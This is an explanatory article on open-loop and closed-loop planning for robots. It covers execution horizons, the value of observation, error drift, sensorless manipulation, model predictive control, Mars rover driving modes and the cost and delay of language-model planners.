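# Open-loop and closed-loop planning in embodied agents, and safety when errors go uncorrected

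## Acting on a fixed plan and acting on observation

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a body, such as a robot arm or a planetary rover. In open-loop execution, the agent carries out actions chosen beforehand, regardless of what it observes along the way. In closed-loop execution, it chooses or changes its actions based on observations, which include any information it receives during the task about the world or the robot's own state. The terms come from control engineering. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems*, the closed-loop example is a driver with open eyes, and the open-loop example is an electric toaster, which heats for the time set on the dial whether or not the bread is burning.

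### One errand, two runs

Suppose a household robot has to bring someone a cup of hot water. Its plan has six steps:

1. Take the cup from the shelf.
2. Carry the cup to the counter and set it down beside the kettle.
3. Lift the kettle.
4. Pour water into the cup.
5. Put the kettle back.
6. Carry the cup to the person.

On the first run, the robot takes one camera image at the start and then works through the list. During step 2, the cup slips out of the gripper and rolls across the floor. The arm completes its movement, opens the empty gripper over the counter and goes on to the kettle. It pours hot water where the cup should be. The robot then puts the kettle back, closes its empty gripper and drives to the person without the cup, even though every movement may have been accurate.

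On the second run, the robot takes a new image after each step. The image after step 2 shows a bare counter and a cup on the floor, so the planning software writes a new list that begins with picking up the cup. The robot leaves the kettle on its base until it has a cup to fill.

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why open-loop execution is difficult in the real world: the plan may be wrong from the start, the robot may carry out a correct plan badly, and the surroundings may change unpredictably. In the kitchen, the plan might leave out the cup, the robot might drop it, or a person might move it while the robot reaches for the kettle.

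### Plans, policies and replanning

The six-step list is a plan in the narrowest sense, a sequence of actions. LaValle uses the word more broadly in *Planning Algorithms* (2006). When future states of the world are unpredictable, a plan can specify actions as a function of the state. Roboticists use the term "policy" for this kind of rule, which maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A policy for the errand would have one entry for a cup on the counter and another for a cup on the floor, and the robot would act on whichever entry matched what it saw.

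*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the settings in which developers train and test language-model agents, represents an open-loop policy as π(aₜ | o₀), where o₀ is the observation before the task begins and aₜ is the action at step t. Every action therefore depends only on that first observation. A closed-loop policy is π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ), so an image taken after step 2 can change the action at step 3.

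Replanning, which means producing a new plan during a task from updated observations, is one way of closing the loop, but the closed-loop formula doesn't require it. Writers disagree about how central it is. LaValle allows for it but prefers plans that already take new information into account. Wang and colleagues define a closed-loop planner as one that writes an initial plan and then at least one more, based on updated information. Much of this difference comes from their subject. They study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as planners that write out steps such as "pick up the cup", and such a model can't write out an action for every state a kitchen might be in.

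Planners also differ in how much of the plan an observation can change. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit closed-loop systems, which keep the initial plan and modify only the next action, from explicit ones, which rewrite all the remaining steps. If the cup falls, changing one action may be enough, but if it breaks, every later step that mentions it is out of date. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Sun and colleagues list Inner Monologue, an early language-model planner that receives reports of success and failure as text, among the systems with a fixed plan, while Wang and colleagues describe it as one that replans.

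### How many actions pass between looks

Open-loop and closed-loop planning differ in the length of the execution horizon, which is how many actions the robot carries out, or how long it acts, before a new observation can change the plan. Wang and colleagues call this the control horizon. The prediction horizon is the number of future actions the planner writes out at once, and it can be longer than the execution horizon. For example, a planner may list six steps, have the robot carry out two, and then rewrite the remaining steps. Language-model planners typically write out a plan for the whole task every time, so Wang and colleagues vary only the execution horizon.

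For the cup that slips on step 2, the horizon determines what has already happened by the time anything can change:

| Execution horizon | Further steps carried out before the next look | Scene at the next look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | 0 | Cup on the floor, kettle on its base |
| 3 steps | 1 | Kettle in the gripper, no cup to fill |
| 4 steps | 2 | Hot water on the counter |
| 6 steps | 4 | Errand over, no cup delivered |

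In general, if the robot looks after every h steps and something goes wrong during step j, it takes h⌈j/h⌉ − j more steps blind before it looks again, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. If the error is equally likely at every step and the task length is a multiple of h, the robot takes an average of (h − 1)/2 blind steps. The table shows the same result for horizons of one and two because the slip occurs just before a look in both cases. If the slip occurred on step 3, the robot with the two-step horizon would take one blind step.

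The formula treats all steps alike, even though some can't be undone. Lengthening the horizon from three steps to four adds only one blind step, but in that step the agent pours the water, which it can't undo whatever it observes later.

Most of the language-model planners that Wang and colleagues review replan either after every action or only when an action fails or needs intervention. Wang and colleagues count the second approach as an execution horizon equal to the whole task. They add that the choice is often an afterthought, made without any stated reason. Replanning on failure works only if some part of the robot reports the failure. If the software that moves the arm checks only whether the arm reached the counter, step 2 counts as a success and the planner does not run again.

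### A robot can be open loop in one layer and closed in another

The software that moves the arm is one layer among several. At the top, a task planner chooses steps such as "pick up the cup". A learned policy then turns the current step and the camera images into movement targets, and a low-level controller drives the joints or wheels towards them. This pattern is common in current robots, though not all of them have every layer. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a humanoid with a slow top layer that interprets scenes and language, a policy that produces joint targets 200 times a second, and a controller for balance and contact that runs 1,000 times a second. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a similar division at Google DeepMind. One model plans the steps and tracks progress, and it hands the movement to a vision-language-action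 model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

Each layer can have its own feedback loop. In a typical joint, a sensor measures the angle, the controller compares it with the target, and the motor pushes to reduce the difference. A loop like this can hold the gripper precisely over the counter while the cup lies on the floor, because its target doesn't include the cup. The arm becomes slightly lighter when the cup falls, but the controller compensates as it would for any other disturbance, so the arm's position doesn't change.

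*When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) describes a frequent arrangement in earlier embodied systems, in which a task planner produced a sequence from the initial state and other modules tried to carry it out. Any feedback often stayed within control, recovery or failure detection. Stanford lecture notes on closed-loop motion planning & control teach a version of this for wheeled robots, in which the designer plans a trajectory open loop, then adds feedback that keeps the robot on it when a wheel slips. The feedback corrects departures from the trajectory but not a trajectory that leads to the wrong place.

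The reverse combination also exists, in which a planner can inspect the kitchen after every step while the arm plays back a precomputed movement within each step. Figure writes that most humanoid robots replay motions planned offline with limited feedback, and that their behaviour collapses if an object shifts. That is a manufacturer's account of its rivals, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave no error rates for its own robot and no count of the attempts behind its footage. Learned policies that predict action chunks, which are short runs of motor actions, fall in between because they act without new observations for a fraction of a second or more at a time.

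LaValle notes that the line between a machine and its environment is arbitrary. In a hierarchy, engineers draw it in several places, so one machine's environment can contain another machine. The task planner's environment includes the arm and its controller, and the planner's only information about them is what they report. Whether a robot is closed loop therefore depends on which layer and which quantity one is considering. On the first run, the robot was closed loop in its joint angles but open loop in the position of the cup.

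### Sensing, recording and responding

A robot can have a sensor and record its output without letting that output change its next action. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, shows the difference. *Research and Applications* (Raphael, Duda and colleagues, 1971) describes its seven "catwhiskers", sensors that registered touch. When a movement ended, the software wrote their state into the robot's stored model of the world. A separate reflex kept the robot from moving while a whisker was touching something, but a program could switch that reflex off. With the reflex off, the whisker still registered the obstacle and the software still recorded the contact afterwards, but the robot kept rolling. Contact could then affect its behaviour only when a higher program read the entry and chose a different action.

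A kitchen robot that films its whole errand can't use the video to correct its mistakes along the way if only an engineer watches it, the next morning. The engineer can find the exact frame in which the cup fell, but by then the water has long since run over the counter.

The content of the feedback a planner receives matters as much as whether it receives any. Shakey's software marked a movement as "settled" once it had ended, but Raphael and colleagues warned that a settled movement had not necessarily succeeded, since a collision also ends a movement. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) likewise says that present-day planners need feedback that distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones, and that errors in the component that detects success can misdirect planning. Replanning is only one possible response to usable feedback. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*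 (2026) lists continuing, retrying, gathering more evidence and handing control to a person as others. It argues that unless outcomes feed back into decisions, an apparent ability to do multi-step tasks is only open-loop action generation.

### From Shakey to language-model planners

Shakey also had an early program for monitoring a plan during execution. A planner called STRIPS wrote the sequence of actions, and an executor called PLANEX ran it. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the method. For each point in the plan, the executor works out which facts must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it checks these sets of facts from the end of the plan backwards. If the facts for the finished task already hold, it stops. Otherwise it finds the latest point whose facts hold and carries out the next action from there. If no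 set holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. In the kitchen, no set would hold after the slip once the robot's model placed the cup on the floor, because even step 1 needs a cup on the shelf. STRIPS would then look for a plan that makes one of the sets true again, such as picking the cup up from the floor, and the executor would return to the original list at step 2. If the model instead showed a cup on the counter that somebody had already filled, the executor would skip the pouring. Fikes illustrated the method with an anticipated scenario, and the experiments that Raphael and colleagues described were still being planned, so these two documents show how the system was designed but not how reliably it worked.

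In the following years, the standard design for robot control sent information one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that carrying out the plan was considered the easy and uninteresting part. When one step went wrong, the later steps ran in the wrong context. Gat describes the usual symptom as "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced subsumption, an architecture with layers of simple sensor-driven behaviours and no stored plan. Robots of this type were quick and good at avoiding collisions, but the most ambitious of them, a can-fetching robot called Herbert, never completed a flawless retrieval on record. The lack of memory also caused problems, because a robot that relies on the current sonar reading can hit a wall whose surface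 reflects the pulse away. Around 1990 at least three groups developed similar compromises that combined a fast feedback controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that picked the next behaviour to suit the situation.

From 2022, researchers used language models as task planners, and the early work soon moved from one-shot plans towards feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues first showed that a language model could write correct, executable plans from a prompt alone. SayCan then multiplied the model's score for each candidate step by an estimate of whether the robot could perform it from its current state, and Inner Monologue fed successes, failures and scene descriptions back into the prompt. Google DeepMind's planner of July 2026 works from continuous video. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it can detect slips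 and spills during a step and retry the step without restarting the whole job. It was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five levels of progress towards completing a task.

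## How much observation during execution is worth

Cameras, progress detectors and repeated planning all take money and time, so a designer needs to know how much they help. One measure from control theory compares the lowest expected cost of any fixed sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost of any policy. Cost can mean time, energy, broken cups or a weighted sum of these, and "expected" means averaged over everything the robot can't predict.

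### A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores observations

The comparison can't favour the fixed sequence. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, count a fixed sequence as a policy too, one that ignores its observations. Since a search over all policies includes every fixed sequence, the best policy can't cost more than the best fixed sequence. If J stands for the expected total cost of a task, then

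value of observation = J(best fixed sequence) − J(best policy) ≥ 0.

In a draft textbook on reinforcement learning, Bertsekas explains that the gap arises because a controller that doesn't know the current state can't adapt when that state is unexpected. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives much the same reason for searching over policies instead of action sequences.

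Suppose the kitchen robot has to put a cup on a shelf that is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the kettle. A plan written beforehand has to name a side, so in half of all kitchens the robot will release the cup where there is no shelf. A robot that looks before choosing a side never drops the cup, so the observation saves an average of half a cup per errand.

That assumes a perfect camera. If the robot identifies the side correctly only 80% of the time, acting on the image breaks 20 cups in a hundred instead of 50, so the observation is worth 0.3 cups per errand. If 90% of kitchens also have the shelf on the left, the plan "always left" breaks 10 cups in a hundred, while a robot that trusts the same camera still breaks 20. Even when the image shows the shelf on the right, the left remains more likely, at about 69%, so the best policy ignores this camera and its images are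 worth nothing. The inequality holds only for the best policy, and a real closed-loop robot that uses its observations poorly can do worse than one that never looks.

The inequality also omits any penalty for observing. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* presents a learning algorithm for problems in which every observation carries a penalty, where an agent can do better by taking several actions in a row without observing. A perfect camera saves half a cup per errand when the shelf is equally likely to be on the left or the right, but only a tenth of a cup when 90% of shelves are on the left. If the penalty for looking is equivalent to losing a fifth of a cup, looking is worthwhile in the first kitchen but not in the second.

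Observation is worth nothing if the robot can predict everything, which requires a known starting state, actions with only one possible outcome, and a model that predicts that outcome exactly. The textbook chapter *Issues and Problems in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explains why. The robot can run any closed-loop policy in simulation and record the actions it chooses. The real run will match the simulation, so a robot that replays the recorded actions follows the same path and performs equally well. The shelf example fails the first requirement because the robot doesn't know where the shelf is, even though the shelf never moves.

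Replanning gains nothing in a fully predictable world either. The remaining part of an optimal plan is also optimal for the remaining task, which Bertsekas calls the principle of optimality. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston runs through Chicago, a driver who replans in Chicago will get the same route to Boston. Bertsekas also notes that in fully predictable problems, a designer can treat several successive actions as a single decision. Under uncertainty this usually isn't possible, because the controller will have more information when it chooses the later actions.

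Uncertainty can also come from the results of the agent's own actions. The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* illustrate this with a two-game chess match. Timid play draws with probability p_d and otherwise loses. Bold play wins with probability p_w, which is below one half, and otherwise loses. One fixed plan is to play boldly in both games, while the closed-loop policy is to play timidly only when ahead. If p_w is 0.45, p_d is 0.9, and one more bold game decides a tied match, the best fixed plan wins the match 42.5% of the time. Checking the score after the first game lets the closed-loop policy win 53.7% of the time, so the player is the favourite in the match despite being the underdog in each game.

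### Twenty steps at 95% each

Suppose a household task has 20 steps, each succeeds with probability 0.95, and all of them have to succeed. An open-loop robot completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now add a check after every step that notices 90% of failures, and let the robot retry a failed step once, again with a 95% chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.99275,

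and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99275²⁰, or about 86%. The arm is no more skilful than before.

If the check detects only half of the failures, the robot completes 59% of its tasks, and if it detects all of them, the robot completes 95%. Extra retries help less. Even with unlimited retries, a robot whose check detects 90% of failures completes only 90% of its tasks, because it never retries after a failure that the check misses. The check can also report a failure after a successful pour, in which case the retry spills onto the counter.

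The arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that a retry has the same odds of success as the first attempt. Neither assumption holds when failures share a cause. If the gripper slipped because the cup is greasy, it will probably slip again. If retries succeed only half the time, the task success rate falls from 86% to 57%. Some failures, such as smashing the cup, make a retry impossible.

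Shared causes can also make the open-loop figure too pessimistic. Suppose the robot's 5% failure rate comes entirely from one kitchen in 20, where the lighting is so bad that every step fails, while every step works in the other 19. The robot completes 95% of its tasks without any checks. Checks and retries would not raise that rate, because retries in the badly lit kitchen would also fail. A check could still stop the robot there.

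Without the independence assumption, the chance of completing the task is still the product of the chances for each step, but each is now the chance that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. These chances can fall as the task goes on even if no step has failed. For example, a robot may set a cup down 3 cm from the planned spot, which counts as success, and then pour some of the liquid outside the cup.

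### How an error grows between looks

A short equation describes deviations of this kind. Let e(t) be the distance in centimetres between the gripper's actual position and the position that the plan assumes, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step,

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + w(t).

Here w(t) is a new random disturbance, zero on average and typically 1 cm in size, and a is the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks. "Typical" means the standard deviation. If the robot starts with no error and the disturbances are independent, the typical error after n steps is

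√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) cm.

With a = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the existing error, as when the sides of a groove push a sliding part back towards the centre. Old disturbances fade as new ones arrive, so the typical error is about 2.3 cm after 25 steps and stays there however long the task lasts.

With a = 1, old errors persist, as they do in a wheeled robot that measures distance travelled only by counting wheel turns. Random disturbances partly cancel one another, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. It reaches 5 cm after 25 steps and 10 cm after 100.

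With a = 1.1, each step increases the existing error by 10%, as happens when a pole tips away from vertical. The typical error is 23.5 cm after 25 steps and more than 2.5 m after 50. Policies trained on human demonstrations can behave similarly, because one small mistake can lead to states the demonstrations never covered.

Now let the robot look every five steps and remove the whole error each time. For a = 1, the error starts again from zero after every look, so it typically reaches √5, or about 2.2 cm, just before the next one. It gets no larger than that after 25 steps or after 1,000. The same schedule does much less for the part in the groove and much more for the pole:

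| Factor a | After 25 steps without correction | Just before each look, with a correction every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 1 | 5.0 cm | 2.2 cm |
| 1.1 | 23.5 cm | 2.8 cm |

Over five steps, the three systems differ by less than a centimetre. A short trial without correction is therefore of little use for predicting how a robot will perform over a long task.

Real corrections leave some error behind. If the camera's typical error is 1 cm and the robot acts fully on each reading, the figure for a = 1 rises from 2.2 to about 2.4 cm. In the groove, where the typical error never exceeds 2.3 cm, a robot that acts fully on a camera with a typical error of 3 cm moves further from the target than if it had ignored the image. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which weights each reading and the robot's prediction by how reliable they are. A correction that arrives late can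 also push the robot the wrong way.

An error that stops growing still adds to the cost at every step. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study a standard control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise and measurements whose quality doesn't depend on the action. They assume the system would settle down if left alone, as it does with a = 0.9, and prove that the advantage of feedback over the best open-loop plan still grows at least in proportion to the length of the task. The drift equation illustrates the size of this advantage. If the cost is the squared error and corrections add nothing to it, a robot in the groove has a cost of about 5.3 per step without observations and 1 per step with a perfect observation every time, so the difference grows by about 4.3 with each step.

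### Plans that work from every starting state

Uncertainty doesn't always make observation valuable. If a fixed sequence works from every state the robot might be in, and takes no more time or effort than the best policy, the robot gains nothing by observing. Planning researchers call the search for sequences that work from every possible state conformant planning. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, contrast it with contingency planning, in which the plan branches according to what the sensors report. In one of their examples, an instrument may not be sterile. Testing it is difficult and sterilising it is easy, so a conformant plan sterilises it without testing it. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has to leave the stove off can turn every knob to "off" without checking which burner is on.

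Smith and Weld explain their planner with a 1980s puzzle called "bomb in the toilet". One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms it. The planner builds a separate graph for each possible world, showing which facts the available actions could make true there, and accepts a plan only if it reaches the goal in both worlds. Dunking both packages works. But a planner without sensing can't confine an action to one world. If it dunks package 1 in case the bomb is there, it also dunks package 1 in the world where the bomb is in package 2.

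Smith and Weld also consider a version of the puzzle in which every dunk clogs the toilet, and a clogged toilet can't take another package. Dunking package 1 then disarms the bomb if it is in that package, but makes it impossible to disarm if it is in package 2, so no fixed sequence is safe. An agent that could see which package held the bomb would still need only one dunk. Observation therefore saves a single unnecessary dunk in the original puzzle, but is needed to guarantee success when dunking clogs the toilet.

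Conformant planning is also difficult. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 possible worlds, each with its own graph. Smith and Weld's planner ignores how likely each world is, so a plan that fails in even one very unlikely world doesn't count as a solution.

### Letting the physics do the sensing

Contact can remove uncertainty that a robot would otherwise need a sensor to resolve. Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, observed that many operations of robot arms eliminate uncertainty about the location and shape of objects by purely mechanical means. For example, a box pushed against a wall ends up touching the wall wherever it began, which amounts to setting a to zero in the direction of the wall in the drift equation.

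Erdmann and Mason (1988) built a method on this effect in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*. They dropped a flat object into a tray in a random orientation and tilted the tray with an industrial robot arm. The object slid into walls, along them and into corners, and some of the tilts reduced the number of its possible orientations. For some objects, a particular sequence of tilts leaves only one. A program worked out the sequence from a simple model of sliding, and the arm carried it out without sensors. Erdmann and Mason summed up the results as "sometimes the programs work".

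LaValle's *Gaining Information Without Sensors* shows how to plan such a sequence, using a ball in a tray with barriers glued to it. The planner doesn't try to estimate where the ball is. It keeps the set X of all the places where the ball could be, and after each tilt u it works out where every one of them leads:

X(k+1) = { f(x, u(k)) : x in X(k) },

where f(x, u) is the place where a ball that starts at x comes to rest after tilt u. At the start, X is the whole tray. A tilt to the left brings many starting places to the same stretch of wall, so the set shrinks. After six well-chosen tilts it contains only the goal, and the ball is there wherever it started. All the information comes from knowing which tilts the tray has made and what each one does to the ball.

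In *Nonprehensile Manipulation* (manipulation without grasping), LaValle describes an early demonstration with an Allen wrench, an L-shaped tool. A few tilts of a tray brought the wrench into one known orientation whatever its starting position.

Peshkin and Sanderson (1988), in *Planning robotic manipulation strategies for workpieces that slide*, also applied the method to factory parts, automating the design of a parts feeder made of fences across a conveyor belt. For each fence, they mapped every position and orientation a part could have beforehand to all those it could have afterwards, then searched for a series of fences guaranteed to work despite the uncertainty. Mannam (2019), in *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, used random actions instead of planned ones. Under some circumstances, a long enough sequence of them brought an object to a single final position and orientation, without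 sensing or any model of the object.

The guarantees cover only the states and effects in the model. If a rough edge makes a part stick to the tray, the robot cannot detect the problem and carries out the remaining tilts anyway. An accident like the falling cup is harder still to recover from, because nothing in an ordinary kitchen guides a cup from the floor back to the counter. Sensorless manipulation works best where engineers can shape the surroundings to suit the task, as they can with a tray or a conveyor belt.

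### Model predictive control

Where no fixed sequence is good enough and a complete policy would take too long to compute, an agent can plan a sequence and use only the beginning of it. Control engineers call this model predictive control, or receding horizon control. Recht (2018) describes it as a combination of simulation and feedback. It runs as a loop:

1. Observe, and estimate the current state.
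2. Simulate from that state, and find the sequence of the next H actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Observe the result.
5. Discard the other H − 1 actions and plan again from the new state.

The prediction horizon is H actions and the execution horizon is one. The cost that the planner minimises in step 2 usually includes a rough estimate of what will remain to be done after the H actions. Without this estimate, a short horizon can lead to poor actions. A planner that simulates only the next few centimetres may send a gripper straight towards a cup and detect too late that a shelf blocks the way.

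According to Recht, the feedback loop corrects for errors in the model as well as for random disturbances. Suppose a gripper is 12 cm from a cup and can move up to 4 cm per step. The model assumes that each movement covers the full distance, but worn joints make every movement fall a quarter short. A fixed plan of three 4 cm movements covers only 9 cm and stops 3 cm from the cup. With model predictive control, the gripper is also 3 cm away after three movements, but the planner then commands a movement of 3 cm and, after observing the remaining distance, one of 0.75 cm. After five movements, the gripper is within 2 mm of the cup, even though the model still assumes that each movement covers the full distance.

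Many such planners simulate a world without noise. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives one justification. Near the planned path, the best policy for the noisy system and the best policy computed as if there were no noise differ only by terms of order ε⁴, where ε measures the size of the noise. Halving the noise therefore makes the leading part of the difference about 16 times smaller. A designer can compute the action sequence with a noise-free model, then separately work out how strongly the robot should respond to departures from it. The robot still needs that response during execution, and the result gives little assurance when the noise is large.

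Ignoring the noise can hurt performance in other problems. *A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) compares two simpler alternatives to the optimal policy, both of which replan before each pricing decision. One replaces the uncertain future with a single best estimate, while the other optimises over the range of possible futures. Planning over the range brought profits about ten times closer to those of the optimal policy, but it needed much more computation. Setting prices is very different from moving a robot arm, so the factor of ten may not carry over to robots.

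Like ordinary model predictive control, both methods observe after every action but compute each plan as if no more observations would come, so they give an action no credit for the information it will bring. Suppose the robot with the cup is facing away from the shelf and would need one step to turn its camera around. The planner has no reason to choose that step, because turning the camera only wastes time in a plan that ignores later observations. *Issues and Problems in Decision Making under Uncertainty* uses the term "dual effect" for situations in which an action affects both the cost and the information available later. Its example is a company's investment in research, which costs money now and allows better decisions later.

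Maynard-Zhang and colleagues calculate how much this weakness can reduce performance. In their model, stronger actions produce stronger measurements, much as a hand has to press on an object to feel its shape. They study a controller that treats its best estimate of the state as if it were the truth. When the estimate is close to zero, the controller acts gently, so the measurement is weak and the controller learns little that could change the estimate. The quantity q measures how strongly the information from the controller's actions feeds into later estimates. If q is very low, no policy beats the best open-loop plan by more than a constant amount, however long the task, but if q is high, even this simple controller beats that plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the task.

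For a range of intermediate values of q, the simple controller measures at every step but gains no more than a constant amount over the open-loop plan. A controller that occasionally acts more strongly just to get a better measurement gains in proportion to the length of the task. The proofs cover a system with one state variable and one action, so they don't show where a robot arm with many joints would fall in that range.

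## Why designers plan ahead without looking again

Model predictive control observes and replans after every action. This works only if the robot can plan quickly compared with how fast its surroundings change, and many robots can't. Observing and replanning may take minutes of computing, require a payment to the company that runs the model, or prevent anyone from checking the whole route before the robot sets off. Designers skip observations to avoid one of these drawbacks, but each benefit depends on conditions that only some robots and tasks meet.

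### Driving blind on Mars

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers landed on Mars in January 2004. Drivers on Earth usually sent them commands once per Martian day, or sol, and chose how much each rover should look during the drive. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes the options. In directed driving, the rover followed a path a person had chosen and took no pictures of the ground ahead. With automatic navigation, or AutoNav, it photographed the terrain, mapped the obstacles and picked a path around them. With visual odometry, it tracked features between images to measure how far it had really moved, which corrected its estimate of its position but didn't reveal obstacles.

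| Driving mode | What the rover used images for | Top speed | Time to drive 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Nothing | 124 m/h | 24 minutes |
| AutoNav | Finding obstacles | 10 to 36 m/h, depending on terrain | 1.4 to 5 hours |
| Visual odometry | Measuring its own movement | 10 m/h | 5 hours |
| AutoNav and visual odometry | Both | 6 m/h | More than 8 hours |

Even directed driving was partly closed loop. The software could check the rover's tilt, suspension and motor currents eight times a second and stop the drive if any of them passed a limit. These checks respond only once the rover has reached a hazard, whereas AutoNav looks for hazards ahead of it.

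The slow modes were slow because of computing. The rovers had a 20 MHz processor, which dozens of software tasks shared, and it often needed two to three minutes for each pair of stereo images. If the rover covers a distance d between looks at wheel speed v, and each look takes a time τ, its average speed is

d / (d/v + τ).

With visual odometry, a rover could drive at most about 60 cm between images, because successive images had to overlap. At 124 m/h, it covers that distance in 17 seconds. But it averaged 10 m/h, or 216 seconds per 60 cm, so it was standing still for more than nine-tenths of the drive.

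The wheels needed the same power in every mode, but the computer and other electronics drew power throughout the drive, even when the rover was standing still. Energy and temperature limits typically allowed one and a half to two hours of driving per sol, so a slower rover covered less distance.

On firm, level ground, the drivers therefore used directed driving for as far as the latest images showed safe terrain, then switched to AutoNav until the time ran out. In an example from Biesiadecki and colleagues, the rover covers 50 m blind in 25 minutes and another 20 m with AutoNav in an hour. AutoNav alone would have needed two to seven hours for the same 70 m. Blind driving worked here because the rover could estimate its position well enough without images. Spirit's position error was only 3% over 2 km. Blind driving still carried some risk even on the plains, where a sand ripple held up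 Opportunity for weeks.

On slopes, looking was faster. Spirit slipped so badly on one 16-degree slope that it made no progress, while a few metres further on it slipped by only 20% on a steeper slope that looked the same. Since the drivers couldn't predict the slip, they could often command only 3 to 10 m of blind driving before the rover might hit an obstacle. With visual odometry, the rover drove at 10 m/h and covered 10 to 20 m in one to two hours. How much time a robot saves by not looking depends on how far it can safely go before it has to look again, and on the slopes that distance was too short.

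Drivers on Earth still had to look for hazards before a directed drive. In the first months they spent up to ten hours preparing a drive of 20 to 40 m, and later two to four hours preparing one of more than 100 m. AutoNav drives took less preparation, but the rover's time was usually scarcer than the drivers'.

### Calls, tokens and waiting

A language-model planner also pauses each time it checks its surroundings, and each call to the model may cost money. Commercial models typically keep no memory between calls, so a planner that calls the model after every step has to resend the instructions, examples and task history each time.

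Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, worked out what this repetition costs in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. If the fixed part of the prompt contains F tokens and each step adds s tokens of history, a task with k calls uses

kF + s·k(k − 1)/2

input tokens. With F = 1,000 and s = 100, ten steps need 14,500 tokens and twenty steps need 39,000. A planner that writes the whole plan at the start reads the 1,000 tokens once.

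ReWOO writes a complete plan with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. Tools such as a Wikipedia search then fill in the placeholders, and a final call to the model uses the plan and results to write the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question, against 9,795 for a method that called the model again after every lookup. Across six test sets, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. But these were question-answering tasks, where a failed search leaves the world unchanged, whereas a robot that drops a cup changes the situation for every later step.

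Hu, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Planner*, made the same comparison for simulated household tasks. They used GPT-3.5 at a price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens and reported the bill for each way of planning:

| How the planner used the model | Cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|
| One full plan, two versions | $1.25 and $1.36 |
| A call for every step, no correction of failures | $5.12 |
| A call for every step, new action after a failure | $12.88 |
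| A call for every step, new plan from the beginning after a failure | $42.55 |
| Tree-Planner: 50 plans at the start, then a choice among them at each step | $4.54 |

The prices are out of date, but the ratios are still informative. Restarting the plan after each failure cost more than 30 times as much as writing one plan, though the planners that wrote only one plan completed far fewer tasks. Tree-Planner shows that much of the extra cost came from repetition rather than from the observations. It generates 50 plans at once and merges those that begin the same way into a tree. At each step the model receives the current observation and picks one of the few available branches, so the prompt no longer needs the long examples and the general description of the house. If an action fails, the planner goes back to an earlier fork and tries another branch. It can't recover if none of the 50 plans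 was right, and missing plans caused about half of the errors that Hu and colleagues examined in a 25-plan version without correction.

The delay from calling the model can matter more than the price. Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents*, timed a simulated robot whose planner ran on GPT-5.6. One round of planning and acting took 27.3 seconds on average, including 26.6 for the planner call. If the kitchen robot had the same planner and moved for ten seconds in each of its six steps, the errand would take about 87 seconds with one plan and about 220 with a call before every step. The image behind each decision would also be nearly half a minute old by the time the arm moved. That does no harm in a still kitchen, but a person can walk across the room in that time. Du and colleagues warn that repeated calls can prevent timely responses in changing surroundings.

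Other systems have delays of the same order. In experiments with *MAESTRO* (2025), a robot system whose planner writes code, 509 replanning calls took an average of 15.5 seconds each, and the slowest took 77.6 seconds. The calls made up 19% of the total running time. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes a robot for shared assembly work that took about 30 seconds to go from instruction to movement. A model that skips long reasoning cut each round of correction to a few seconds but gave less stable results.

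Some designers accept the delay of replanning often. *CLARO* (2026), a system for grasping objects in clutter, makes a median of 17 planner calls per task, which take about 32 seconds of model time. The stated reason is that a grasp may fail, an object may shift, or a push may uncover something the camera couldn't see before. Clutter makes the next scene hard to predict, so a long plan would soon be wrong.

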